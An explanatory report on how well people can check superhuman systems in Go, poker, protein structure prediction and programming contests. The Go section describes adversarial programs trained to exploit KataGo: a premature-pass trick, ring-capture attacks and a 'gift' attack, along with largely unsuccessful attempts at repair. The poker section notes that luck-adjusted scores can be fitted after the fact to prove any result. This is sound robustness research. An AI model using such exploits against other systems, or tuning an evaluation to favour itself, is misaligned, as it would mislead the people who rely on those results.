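A match in July 2026 provided a small outside check. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favor in each game. The handicap is worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报 (Yangcheng Evening News), in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin had five hours a game and KataGo had 20 seconds a move. The news site 观察者网 (Guancha), citing a Korean newspaper, reports in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) that KataGo had previously beaten professionals decisively at this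 handicap. Shin's win fits the view that the best human play has improved, but three games by one player are too few to show by how much.

### A program trained to beat KataGo

Shin Jin-seo won by avoiding fights and protecting his lead. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) describe another way to beat KataGo, one that needs no handicap. They trained a program, the adversary, solely to defeat KataGo.

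KataGo learned by playing against itself. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the researchers had to be able to run the network on any position but did not need to see its weights. The adversary started from random play and would have lost every game to the finished KataGo, so the researchers first trained it against an early version from KataGo's training. Whenever it was winning often enough, they gave it a stronger version, and later one that searched more positions before each move.

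The first successful adversary won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game before KataGo's territory counted under the scoring rules. The researchers blocked this trick and trained a second adversary, which found a much more serious weakness. This adversary lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses just one move before the capture.

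KataGo's search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before a move. At 4,096 visits, when KataGo is already much stronger than the best people, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 36 of 50 games.

The adversary is otherwise a poor player. Amateurs beat it, it beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs. Elo ratings can't describe this circle, because they put all players in a single order. KataGo still counts as superhuman, because parity is about performance under agreed conditions, and in ordinary games KataGo is far better than any person. But the circle shows that we can't infer from those games that it plays well in every position.

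People could also learn the adversary's method. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied its games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, with no computer help during play. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a professional practically certain to beat anyone. He beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program, and other people used the method against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. The conditions differed, but this suggests that people understood the method well enough to adapt it to other programs, while the adversary depended more on how KataGo in particular plays.

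Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before, although professionals and enthusiasts had been playing and studying with KataGo since 2019. This is probably because sensible play rarely produces the positions needed to exploit them. Professionals have also learned to trust the programs. According to 羊城晚报, when a program starts a fight or ignores one of its groups that is not yet safe, its opponent can be almost certain that the program has a good reply. That assumption is nearly always right, but it discourages players from checking whether the ignored group is about to die.

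Finding the flaw took about 2,200 GPU-days of computing, or 14% of what KataGo's training had used. An expert could then recognise it from game records. People could therefore still judge this gross error, but they needed a machine to find it. KataGo's long record of wins had not revealed it, because a game tests only the positions that arise in it.

### Attempts to repair the flaw

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with such rings as the starting point for a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 of its games against the latest network, even with the network at just 32 visits. Those losses showed only that KataGo was safe from that particular opponent. After the researchers trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, it was again winning almost half its games, with KataGo at 4,096 visits.

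*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. The table shows how often the best ring attack on each program succeeded. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the work.

| Program attacked | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
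| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The rates do not fall steadily, partly because each comes from a different attack. The nine-round defence alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the improved KataGo. The final version of KataGo beat every earlier adversary but lost 42% of its games to the last one. Another adversary, trained separately with less than 5% of the computing used for the defended program, won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096. The defence therefore made KataGo harder to beat, at least when it searched more.

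The last row of the table shows a test of one explanation for the flaw. KataGo's developer had suggested that its type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe and misapply it to large rings. Tseng and colleagues built a strong program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, but it also lost to ring attacks. They now think that self-play training may cause the flaw, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never have to learn about such positions. They have not tested this.

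Researchers also found a weakness unrelated to rings. In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it needs to capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, though it works less well when KataGo searches more. In February 2024, the developers added examples of this attack and of newer ring attacks to KataGo's training. The newest ring attack, against the May 2024 network, uses a larger, more oblong ring. To a person, the various rings look much alike and are equally easy to defend against, but training KataGo on one kind does not reliably teach it to defend against the next. A human expert could carry out several of the new attacks by hand.

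### Dating the three ends in Go

People's unaided judgment was already unreliable in March 2016, when commentators could not tell who was winning game two, though people could still spot the bad moves in game four. By January 2017 Master had beaten the best professionals 60 times in a row, and by October, the weaker of two programs was the one that agreed more with professionals. By these dates, unaided judgment stopped working roughly 10 to 19 months after parity, compared with 7 to 26 years in chess, counted from Deep Blue's match. Counted from the Ke Jie match, it stopped working within five months, or had already stopped before the match. This evidence is indirect, since none of these events tested whether professionals could sort a program's good moves from its bad ones.

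How long people could usefully help a Go program depends on its opponent. Go has no record comparable to freestyle chess, so nobody can say when professionals stopped being able to improve a program's play in ordinary games. Master's large lead suggests that this happened early. But against an opponent using a ring attack, a person who knew the attack could still have saved KataGo from losing in 2024, eight years after parity, by noticing that the ring was in danger.

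Go players can still learn from programs that beat them, just as grandmasters could still learn some of AlphaZero's chess ideas long after chess programs had matched human play. Professionals now use the new corner sequences and, as measured by KataGo, play better in positions they cannot have memorised. People also understand something about the rings that the strongest programs had still not fully learned by 2024.

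## Poker: play that only statistics can judge

In poker, each player sees only part of the position, and whether a bet was good depends partly on what the player would have done with other cards. Expert opinion on a single play was therefore a poor test of skill, even when people were still better than programs. In chess and Go, by contrast, both players see the whole board, and how good a move is depends only on the position.

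The programs below play Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards, and the players bet in four rounds as five shared cards appear on the table. A player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the last bet) or raise. In limit games the rules fix the size of each bet, while in no-limit games players can bet everything they have. Results are given in big blinds. The big blind is a forced bet that one player makes before seeing any cards. Strong professionals win around 5 big blinds per 100 hands, while someone who folds every hand of the two-player game loses 75.

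### Why one hand is weak evidence

The better player often loses a hand because the opponent has better cards. If a bet makes the opponent fold, the bettor's cards stay face down, so nobody else learns whether the bet was a bluff.

Seeing the hidden cards would not be enough to judge a bet either. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that a player has to bluff sometimes but would do badly by bluffing all the time, so the value of an action depends on how often the player takes it. If a player bets only with the best possible hand, opponents will learn to fold, and the bet will win very little. Good players therefore sometimes bet and sometimes hold back with the same cards in the same situation. To judge one bet, an expert would need to know how often the player makes it with every other hand the player might hold.

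### Equilibrium strategies and exploitability

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose at random, with each option equally likely. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does, as long as the players take turns in each seat.

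The exploitability of a strategy is how much a perfect opponent could win from it, compared with an equilibrium strategy:

exploitability of s = v − min u(s, t)

The function u(s, t) is the average result of strategy s against strategy t, and the minimum covers every strategy t an opponent could choose. The term v is the average result of an equilibrium strategy against its toughest opponent, and it is zero in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a player picks rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. An opponent who always picks paper wins 40% of the games and loses 30%, so the strategy's exploitability is 0.1 points a game.

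In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) could calculate the exact exploitability of their two-player limit hold'em program, Cepheus, meaning how much a perfect opponent could win from it. Cepheus, first announced in January 2015, learned by playing against itself. For each action in each situation, it kept a running total of how much better that action would have done than its current play, and it shifted its play toward actions with high totals. After 1,579 passes through the game, which took 68.5 days on about 4,800 processor cores, a perfect opponent could win just under 0.1 big blinds per 100 hands from it.

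Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because a lifetime of play could not reveal such a small flaw. A person playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. Even if that person played the perfect counter-strategy without a mistake, luck could still hide an advantage of 0.1 big blinds per 100 hands.

This calculation is an outside check that doesn't depend on luck or a human opponent, and match results are a poor substitute for it. Two earlier programs performed about equally well against Cepheus, with Hyperborean 2009 losing 1.9 big blinds per 100 hands and Polaris 2008 losing 2.2. But a perfect opponent could have won 44 big blinds per 100 hands from Hyperborean and only 24 from Polaris.

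### How many hands a match needs

No-limit hold'em has more than 10^160 decision points, too many for an exact calculation, so researchers have relied mainly on matches. Suppose a player's true advantage is e per hand, and results vary from hand to hand with standard deviation σ. The average over n hands then has a standard error of σ/√n. The advantage stands out from luck at the usual 95% level when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which requires

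n ≈ (1.96σ/e)²

*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds per hand over a million simulated hands of two-player no-limit hold'em. A strong professional's advantage is 5 big blinds per 100 hands, or 0.05 per hand, so confirming it with 95% confidence takes (1.96 × 13 / 0.05)², or about 260,000 hands. That is 108 days of play at 200 hands an hour and 12 hours a day. Even then, a player with exactly this advantage would have only about a 50% chance of having it confirmed, and raising that chance to 80% takes about twice as many hands.

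Limit poker is less variable. With a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, the same advantage takes about 38,000 hands to confirm.

### Removing luck with AIVAT

AIVAT, the method that Burch and colleagues introduced, reduces the number of hands by subtracting an estimate of luck from each result. Whenever chance makes a choice with known probabilities, such as dealing a card, the method compares the estimated value of the situation before and after:

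adjusted result = chips won + sum of (average value before the choice − value after it)

Suppose each player has bet 100 big blinds, one card will decide the hand, and the program has a three-in-four chance of winning. Its average result is +50. If it loses, the correction is 50 − (−100) = 150, which turns the result of −100 into +50. If it wins, the correction is 50 − 100 = −50, which turns the result of +100 into +50. The corrected result therefore doesn't depend on the luck of the last card.

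The estimates don't have to be accurate, because bad estimates remove less luck but still don't favour either player. If the program wins three times in four, and the estimates are wrongly set at +60 for a win and −60 for a loss, the average value before the card is +30. The adjusted results are then +70 for a win and −10 for a loss, which still average +50.

AIVAT makes the same correction for the program's own random choices, since researchers know the probability of each choice. It also averages over the other private cards that the program could have held while playing the same way. It cannot do this for human players, because nobody knows the probabilities of their choices. In the simulations, it cut the standard deviation from 13 big blinds to about 4, which reduces the number of hands needed from 260,000 to about 25,000.

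The method is safe only if researchers choose the estimates before they see the hands. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) took hands from a match between the program Pluribus and 13 professionals and fitted the estimates afterwards. They could "prove" that every player had won and, with different estimates, that every player had lost. They know of no published match in which researchers fitted the estimates this way.

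### From Claudico to Pluribus

The table gives each program's result in big blinds per 100 hands, with 95% margins where the published figures allow them. All the matches were no-limit.

| Program | Opponents | Hands | Actual result | Result after AIVAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | 4 professionals, one at a time | 80,000 | −9.1 | none |
| DeepStack, late 2016 | 33 professionals, one at a time | 44,852 | +49.2 ± 22.0 | +48.6 ± 4.0 |
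| Libratus, January 2017 | 4 professionals, one at a time | 120,000 | +14.7 | none |
| Pluribus, 2019 | 5 professionals at a table of six | 10,000 | −7.0 ± 17.2 | +4.8 ± 4.9 |

Claudico lost by a margin that professionals consider huge, yet Burch and colleagues describe the result as only on the edge of statistical significance. That fits the formula, by which it takes about 78,000 hands to detect an advantage of this size if the standard deviation is 13.

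DeepStack's margin was much larger, but its opponents were a weaker test. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that only 11 of the 33 players completed the 3,000 hands requested, and Brown and Sandholm note that the players were not specialists in the two-player game. Individual chip totals can also be misleading. Martin Sturc, who ranked first among the professionals, finished his 3,000 hands ahead by 51.5 big blinds per 100 hands. After AIVAT corrected for luck, his estimated result was a loss of 7 big blinds per 100 hands, plus or minus 12.

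Libratus played four specialists for 20 days, with $120,000 of the prize money depending on their results. It finished $1,766,250 in chips ahead, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. If the hands were independent, luck would produce a margin that large about once in 5,000 matches. The hands weren't quite independent, because both sides adapted during the match, but they played 120,000 of them, about four times as many as the formula requires.

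Pluribus is the hardest case to judge from results. Facebook AI, which helped build it, announced that Pluribus would have won about $5 a hand if each chip were worth a dollar. That figure was calculated with AIVAT, which adjusts for luck. In actual chips, Pluribus lost about $7 a hand. The adjusted win was 1.92 standard errors above zero. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* used a one-sided test, which this result passed, but it fell just short of the two-sided threshold of 1.96. A second experiment supports the paper's conclusion. Two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost an average of 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands after adjustment, with a margin of error of 2.9.

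Other researchers can't fully repeat the adjustment because Pluribus's action probabilities are not public. When Kim and Sandholm corrected only for the luck of the cards, their estimates were slightly negative and too uncertain to show who was better. The record of the hands alone is therefore not enough to establish that Pluribus was superhuman.

### Bets that professionals thought weak

Many players considered it a mistake to call at the end of one betting round and then open the next with a bet, a play known as a donk bet. Pluribus, which had learned without any human games, made donk bets far more often than professionals do. In the limit game, Cepheus played more hands than most people would when it was not the dealer, and it was much more likely to re-raise with a low pair such as threes. As dealer, it almost never made the last raise allowed in the first round, even with two aces,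 although some strong players did so with many different hands.

The professionals had been right about other plays. Most thought that a player who enters the hand should usually raise rather than just call the big blind. As dealer, Cepheus opened with a call only 0.06% of the time, and Pluribus made such calls early in training but then largely stopped.

These differences don't prove that the human habits were wrong. A game can have several equilibria, and Bowling and colleagues warn that another equilibrium might call for different play from Cepheus's. Pluribus's results also come from its whole strategy, so they cannot show that donk bets in particular made money.

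Players can now study such questions with a solver, a program that calculates near-equilibrium play for a chosen situation. From 2015, Cepheus's website let visitors inspect its strategy, and companies such as GTO Wizard sell study tools built around their own programs. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of mistake. A value mistake is an action that equilibrium play never includes and that loses money against a perfect opponent. A solver can identify one in a single hand. A frequency mistake means using a reasonable action too often or too rarely, such as picking rock 40% of the time in rock-paper-scissors, and it shows up only over many hands.

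### Language models at poker

The same scoring problems affect tests of language models. In March 2026 Provost and colleagues, who work for GTO Wizard, had 14 models each play 5,000 hands against the company's program and used AIVAT to score them. The best, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands, compared with 136 for the much older GPT-4. GPT-5.3 misread the suits of its own cards in about 2% of hands. It also varied its actions too little, and an expert who noticed the pattern might have won more than the company's program, which does not adapt to its opponents.

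*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had ten models play one another, with 20,000 hands for each pair. The models played each deal twice, swapping seats the second time, so that both had the same cards. The results rank the models reliably but do not compare them with people.

Smaller tests can provide very little evidence of skill. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) includes a preliminary comparison using 50 deals of limit hold'em, each played from both seats. With a standard deviation of 5 big blinds per hand, 100 independent hands give a margin of error of 98 big blinds per 100 hands, more than a player loses by folding every time. Swapping seats narrows this margin, but probably not enough to detect a professional's usual advantage. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports that language models can play at expert level without extra training or a solver.

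### Whether poker had a window

By the time poker programs matched professionals, people probably could no longer judge single plays unaided. In the two-player limit game, programs reached that level in 2008, when Polaris narrowly beat professionals after narrowly losing to them in 2007. A perfect opponent could have won 24 big blinds per 100 hands from the 2008 version, almost five times a strong professional's usual margin. The professionals therefore lost to a program with large flaws that they had not managed to exploit.

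The no-limit game was similar. Professionals beat Claudico by 9 big blinds per 100 hands in 2015. Within two years, researchers had a search method that could beat several programs built on similar principles by more than 300 per 100, four times what those programs would have lost by always folding. Like the adversary that beat KataGo at Go, the method searched for the best replies to one opponent. It also had full access to the opponent's probabilities, which no professional has. It found no weakness in DeepStack, though a better search might. Experts could surely still recognise gross errors, such as folding an unbeatable hand, but none of these matches tested how many subtler errors they would catch.

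People could still help a program that played at their level, even without meaning to. During the 2017 match, Libratus's opponents looked for bet sizes that it handled badly. Each night the program worked out better replies to about three of the sizes they had used most and added them to its strategy. Poker has no later record of teams of players and solvers that would show when such help stopped being useful.

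Players can understand why a good strategy includes bluffs, but nobody can work through the roughly 10^13 distinct decision points behind Cepheus's exact frequencies. Since 2015, seven years after programs reached parity with human experts in heads-up limit hold'em, people have relied on the exploitability calculation to trust those frequencies. Bowling and colleagues tested that calculation on smaller games and against independent calculations for simple strategies. Six-player poker has no equivalent guarantee, because an equilibrium strategy can lose when there are more than two players. The published evidence that Pluribus plays six-player poker better than professionals comes from 20,000 hands, with the results adjusted for luck.

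## Protein structure: predictions judged by experiment

Long before programs could predict the shapes of proteins accurately, researchers could check the predictions by measuring the shapes in a laboratory. This is slow, though, and the measurements are sometimes wrong.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred, that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can cheaply read a protein's sequence, the order of its amino acids, but measuring its shape can take months or years. According to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), they had measured the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences. The prediction task is to work out the shape from the sequence.

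### Why experts could not judge by eye

An expert can reject a predicted shape in which atoms overlap or the chain bends at impossible angles, but many wrong shapes pass these tests. Chemists once hoped that geometry and model-building would reveal the rules of protein structure, but the first measured structures were surprisingly irregular, as Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) recount in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*.

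Judging protein models by how plausible they look can even favour the worse one. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared 102 predictions with experimental structures of the same proteins. The chain's angles were in the favoured range for 98% of the amino acids in the predictions and 97% in the experimental structures. Only 0.2% of the predicted side chains, the groups of atoms that distinguish one amino acid from another, had unusual shapes, compared with 1.5% of the experimental ones. An expert judging by chemistry alone would have preferred the predictions, but the experimental structures fitted the measurements much better.

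People could not determine protein structures well without measuring them, so parity here means that predictions match experiments about as closely as experiments match each other.

### A blind contest

In the early 1990s several groups reported success at predicting protein structures, but some of them may have already known the structures. John Moult and other scientists responded in 1994 by founding CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which takes place every two years. Experimenters supply the sequences of proteins whose structures they have not yet published, or in some cases not yet worked out. Teams typically have three weeks to return predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structures, without knowing which team made which prediction.

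CASP's main score is the GDT, or global distance test. A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one as closely as it can and checks the position of one particular carbon atom in each amino acid:

GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

P1 is the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1 ångström (Å) of their measured positions, and P2, P4 and P8 are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 Å. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. If the four percentages are 60, 80, 90 and 100, the GDT is their average, 82.5.

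Root-mean-square error, a typical way to average the errors, would be more misleading than GDT. Suppose a prediction places 95 of 100 amino acids perfectly and the other five, a loose tail, 30 Å from where they belong. Its root-mean-square error is 6.7 Å, the same as for a prediction with every atom 6.7 Å out of place. The first prediction has a GDT score of 95 and the second 25.

According to a rough guide from Lupas and colleagues, a prediction that scores 20 is largely random, and one that scores 50 has the right overall shape. Above 80, more and more details are right, and above 95 a prediction is as accurate as a model built from experimental data.

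### AlphaFold in 2018 and 2020

CASP scores changed little between 2002 and 2016. The next advance came from comparing related proteins, which keep similar shapes even as their sequences change. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, the amino acids there are probably touching. Neural networks learned to use these patterns to estimate the distances between amino acids.

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, first competed in 2018. It predicted a range of likely distances for each pair of amino acids and then folded a chain to fit them. It won, but produced the best model in only about a third of cases. AlphaFold2, which competed in 2020, used a single network to predict atomic positions from sequences, so its developers could train every part to improve the final structure. Its median GDT was 92.4. On the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the second-best models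 scored below 60.

The assessors knew AlphaFold2 only as group 427. One of them, Nick Grishin, concluded that the group was either close to solving the problem or "they cheated somehow". Lupas and colleagues could test this with a receptor from a microbe. They had failed for almost a decade to interpret their X-ray measurements of it, so there was no known structure to copy. Such measurements lack some of the information needed to compute a structure, but a model already close to the right shape can supply what is missing. AlphaFold2's prediction was close enough for them to solve the structure readily, while the other teams' models had too many local errors.

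Many in the field concluded that the problem was solved for single proteins. But by the rough guide above, a median of 92.4 means that more than half of the predictions fell short of experimental accuracy. The claim that predictions matched experiments in 2020 therefore depends on how precise the experiments are.

### From CASP15 to CASP17

The best scores for single proteins rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues think most predictions now agree with experiment as closely as experimental uncertainty allows (*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, 2025). But nearly all the successful entries used some version of AlphaFold, so shared errors could also have held scores down. Large proteins were still difficult. In 2024 the best available score was below 90 for 21 of the 54 structures or parts of structures,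 and 18 of those came from proteins of at least 500 amino acids.

Other kinds of structure are further from parity:

- **Protein complexes**, in which several chains fit together, improved enormously in 2022. In 2024 even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of them to high accuracy, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*.
- **Antibodies bound to their targets** are especially hard, probably because the two sides did not evolve together and so lack matching mutations. The most successful group in 2024 still did poorly on three of eight.
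- **Drug-like molecules bound to proteins** came out with a median error just over 1 Å in AlphaFold3's predictions. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest 1 Å as a realistic limit for chemists choosing what to make next, so about half of the predictions were good enough. These were mostly well-studied proteins, and accuracy falls sharply for unfamiliar combinations.
- **RNA**, a chemical relative of DNA, came out badly whenever no similar structure was available, and deep learning did no better than older methods.
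- **Proteins with more than one shape** also defeated most methods. Of ten such targets, which included some RNA and DNA, only one yielded an accurate structure of a previously unknown shape.

The organisers chose the categories for CASP17, held in 2026, to concentrate on these weaknesses. The previous results suggested a plateau, according to CASP's page *17th Community Wide Experiment* (2026). The first news came from the Rome conference at the end of November. 毛 and 杨 (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their results. The report gives rankings but no accuracy scores, so readers can't tell from it whether the plateau has ended.

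### When the measured structure is wrong

CASP compares predictions with experimental structures, which are themselves interpretations of data. X-ray crystallography and cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules, produce a three-dimensional map of density. Experimenters then build a model of the atoms to fit the map. Where the map is blurred, they can place atoms wrongly, and a correct prediction then loses points.

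This happened in 2020 with the protein T1029, whose structure came from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a method that infers shape from the magnetic signals of atoms. The best prediction scored only 47 out of 100, according to *Assessment of Prediction Methods for Protein Structures Determined by NMR*. But AlphaFold2's model fitted the NMR data at least as well as the official structure did. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* describes how researchers used the model to reanalyse the data and arrived at a revised structure that also did better on other tests. For T1027, a protein from the same contest that moves a great deal, the experimenters' structure fitted the data better than AlphaFold2's did.

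In 2024 accurate predictions helped experimenters find and correct clear errors in three structures that they had submitted as solved. Mulvaney, Kryshtafovych and Topf (2025), in *Cryo‐EM Analysis in CASP16*, also found a spot where the experimenters had built an amino acid in its common form, while many predictions had the rarer form, which fitted the map better. They warn that the predictions fitted worse in many more places. They could tell which fitted better only because the experimenters had submitted their maps along with their models.

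In *Using deep-learning predictions reveals a large number of register errors in PDB depositions*, Sánchez Rodríguez, Simpkin and colleagues (2024) checked 16,662 published structures with fairly blurred maps for register errors. In a register error, the path of the chain is right but the amino acids are in the wrong places along it, like a shirt buttoned one hole out. They compared the amino acids that touch in each published structure with those that AlphaFold2 predicts will touch. They flagged possible register errors in 17% of the structures, affecting 2.3% of the amino acids.

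For 403 of these suspected errors, a sharper structure of the same protein was available, and in 87% of those cases the method found no error in the sharper one. AlphaFold2 was probably trained on many of the sharper structures, so this is not fully independent support. The original measurements provide a better test. When the researchers shifted the amino acids as AlphaFold2 suggested, the fit to these measurements improved in about 80% of cases. But a separate program that works from the maps confirmed only 90 of the 1,556 suspected errors that were long enough for it to detect, perhaps because it works poorly on blurred maps. The method also raised at least one false alarm, when it flagged the less familiar of the two ways the protein calcineurin can fold.

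Experimenters are also starting to use predictions in their measurements. According to *AlphaFold two years on*, both major software packages for crystallography can now import AlphaFold models. For one CASP16 target, parts of the map were so blurred that the experimenters filled them in with AlphaFold models, so scoring predictions on those parts means comparing them with other predictions.

### Confident predictions that did not fit

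Terwilliger and colleagues tested AlphaFold2's predictions against density maps so that they didn't have to rely on the published structures. They had computed the maps from X-ray data with the help of AlphaFold predictions and without the published structures, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the maps, compared with 0.86 for the published structures, where 1 is a perfect fit. Some predictions were slightly bent or had whole sections at the wrong angle, but correcting for this raised their average only to 0.67.

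AlphaFold2 gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The table shows how far the predicted positions were from those in the published structures. For comparison, the last row shows how much two measured structures of the same protein differ when the protein crystallised in different ways.

| Confidence (pLDDT) | Median error | More than 2 Å off |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
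| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein, different crystal | 0.3 Å | 5% |

Even the most confident predictions were therefore about twice as far from the published structures as structures from two crystals of the same protein are from each other. Predictions of side chains were worse. Among amino acids with a confidence of at least 70, 7% had side chains that clearly conflicted with the map and 20% had side chains that differed substantially from the published structure, compared with 2% and 6% for pairs of crystals. Predictions were just as likely to be wrong for the amino acids that the experimenters' papers mentioned by name.

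GDT misses most of this because it leaves out side chains and counts an atom 0.9 Å out of place as perfect. AlphaFold2 reached parity on the overall fold of many single proteins, but not on the finer detail a chemist needs to fit a drug into a pocket.

### What the confidence score can and cannot do

The score predicts another measure, the LDDT. The LDDT is the share of distances between nearby atoms in the measured structure that the prediction reproduces, averaged over tolerances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains that, during training, part of AlphaFold2's network learned from known structures to estimate the LDDT. It can then estimate the LDDT for a new protein without a measured structure.

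The estimates are good on average. In DeepMind's tests, they were equally likely to be too high or too low, and their correlation with the true values was 0.76. They were also good on structures published after the training data ended. In CASP16, organisers gave teams about 8,000 models of each protein and asked them to pick the most accurate. AlphaFold2's own scores were the best available way to judge its models without measuring the protein. On 24 proteins where the choice mattered, the models picked using those scores were typically 0.02 below the best available on the LDDT's scale of 0 to 1, compared with about 0.05 for the best independent methods.

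An AI system can be good at predicting structures without being good at judging its own predictions. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) found that general-purpose coding agents with access to databases could predict structures reasonably well, but chose among their own attempts barely better than chance.

A correlation of 0.76 leaves over 40% of the variation in accuracy unexplained. The score also describes the surroundings of each amino acid, so two well-predicted sections can both score highly even when the angle between them is wrong. This probably explains some of the large errors in the top row of the table. AlphaFold's scores for interfaces, where separate proteins meet, need adjusting before they can be used as probabilities. Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026) do this in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* by fitting the scores to the quality of predictions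 whose correct structures are known.

### How much anyone can test

People have never been able to confirm predicted protein structures by unaided judgment. Experts could reject absurd shapes, but in 2020 the assessors could not tell whether they were seeing a breakthrough or cheating until they tested a prediction on unexplained data. No one can follow in detail why the network puts a particular loop where it does. Lupas and colleagues suspect that the problem may have been too hard for the human mind.

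People may have continued to improve predictions for a little while after parity in 2020. For much of CASP's history, teams that adjusted their predictions by hand beat fully automatic servers, but in 2024 a server scored highest for single proteins. However, CASP did not test the same system with and without a person. Hybrid methods did best on antibodies, which suggests that human ideas about physics may still help with harder targets.

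Experiment can still settle most disputes about a single protein if the data are sharp enough, but there are far fewer measurements than predictions. DeepMind's database holds predictions for about 200 million proteins, roughly 2,000 for every one that laboratories had measured by 2021. In May 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reported that a new atlas, made with a program called ESMFold2, had greatly increased the number of predictions again. Nobody will measure most of these proteins, so users have to rely on confidence scores to decide which predictions to trust and which to check.

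Measuring a random sample of proteins can show whether the scores deserve that trust. If 10% of some class of predictions are badly wrong, measuring 400 chosen at random would usually put the rate between 7% and 13%, however large the class. But laboratories choose proteins that interest them and are rigid enough to measure, so their samples aren't random. In Terwilliger and colleagues' sample, 86% of amino acids had a confidence above 90, compared with 36% across all human proteins. Some amino acids with lower confidence are in stretches that have no fixed shape, so there is no single correct structure to measure.

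## Competitive programming: programs judged by hidden tests

A programming contest can check a program in seconds by running it on inputs its author has never seen, whereas checking a predicted protein structure in a laboratory can take months. The check works the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote the program. In most working software, though, tests cover only part of what people want, so programmers still read each other's code.

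### How a contest judge works

Contestants typically have about three hours to solve 5 to 10 problems. Each problem describes a task and gives a few example inputs with the right outputs. Contestants send their programs to a server, called the judge, which runs them on hidden inputs. In most contests the judge accepts a program only if every output is right and the program stays within limits on time and memory. Contestants learn whether their program passed, but they may not learn the reason for a failure.

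*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a medium-difficulty problem called Backspace. It gives two strings of letters, s and t. Someone types s one letter at a time but may press Backspace instead of typing any given letter. Backspace deletes the last letter still on the screen. The program must decide whether that person can end up with t. The strings can be up to 100,000 letters long, and the program has two seconds to run.

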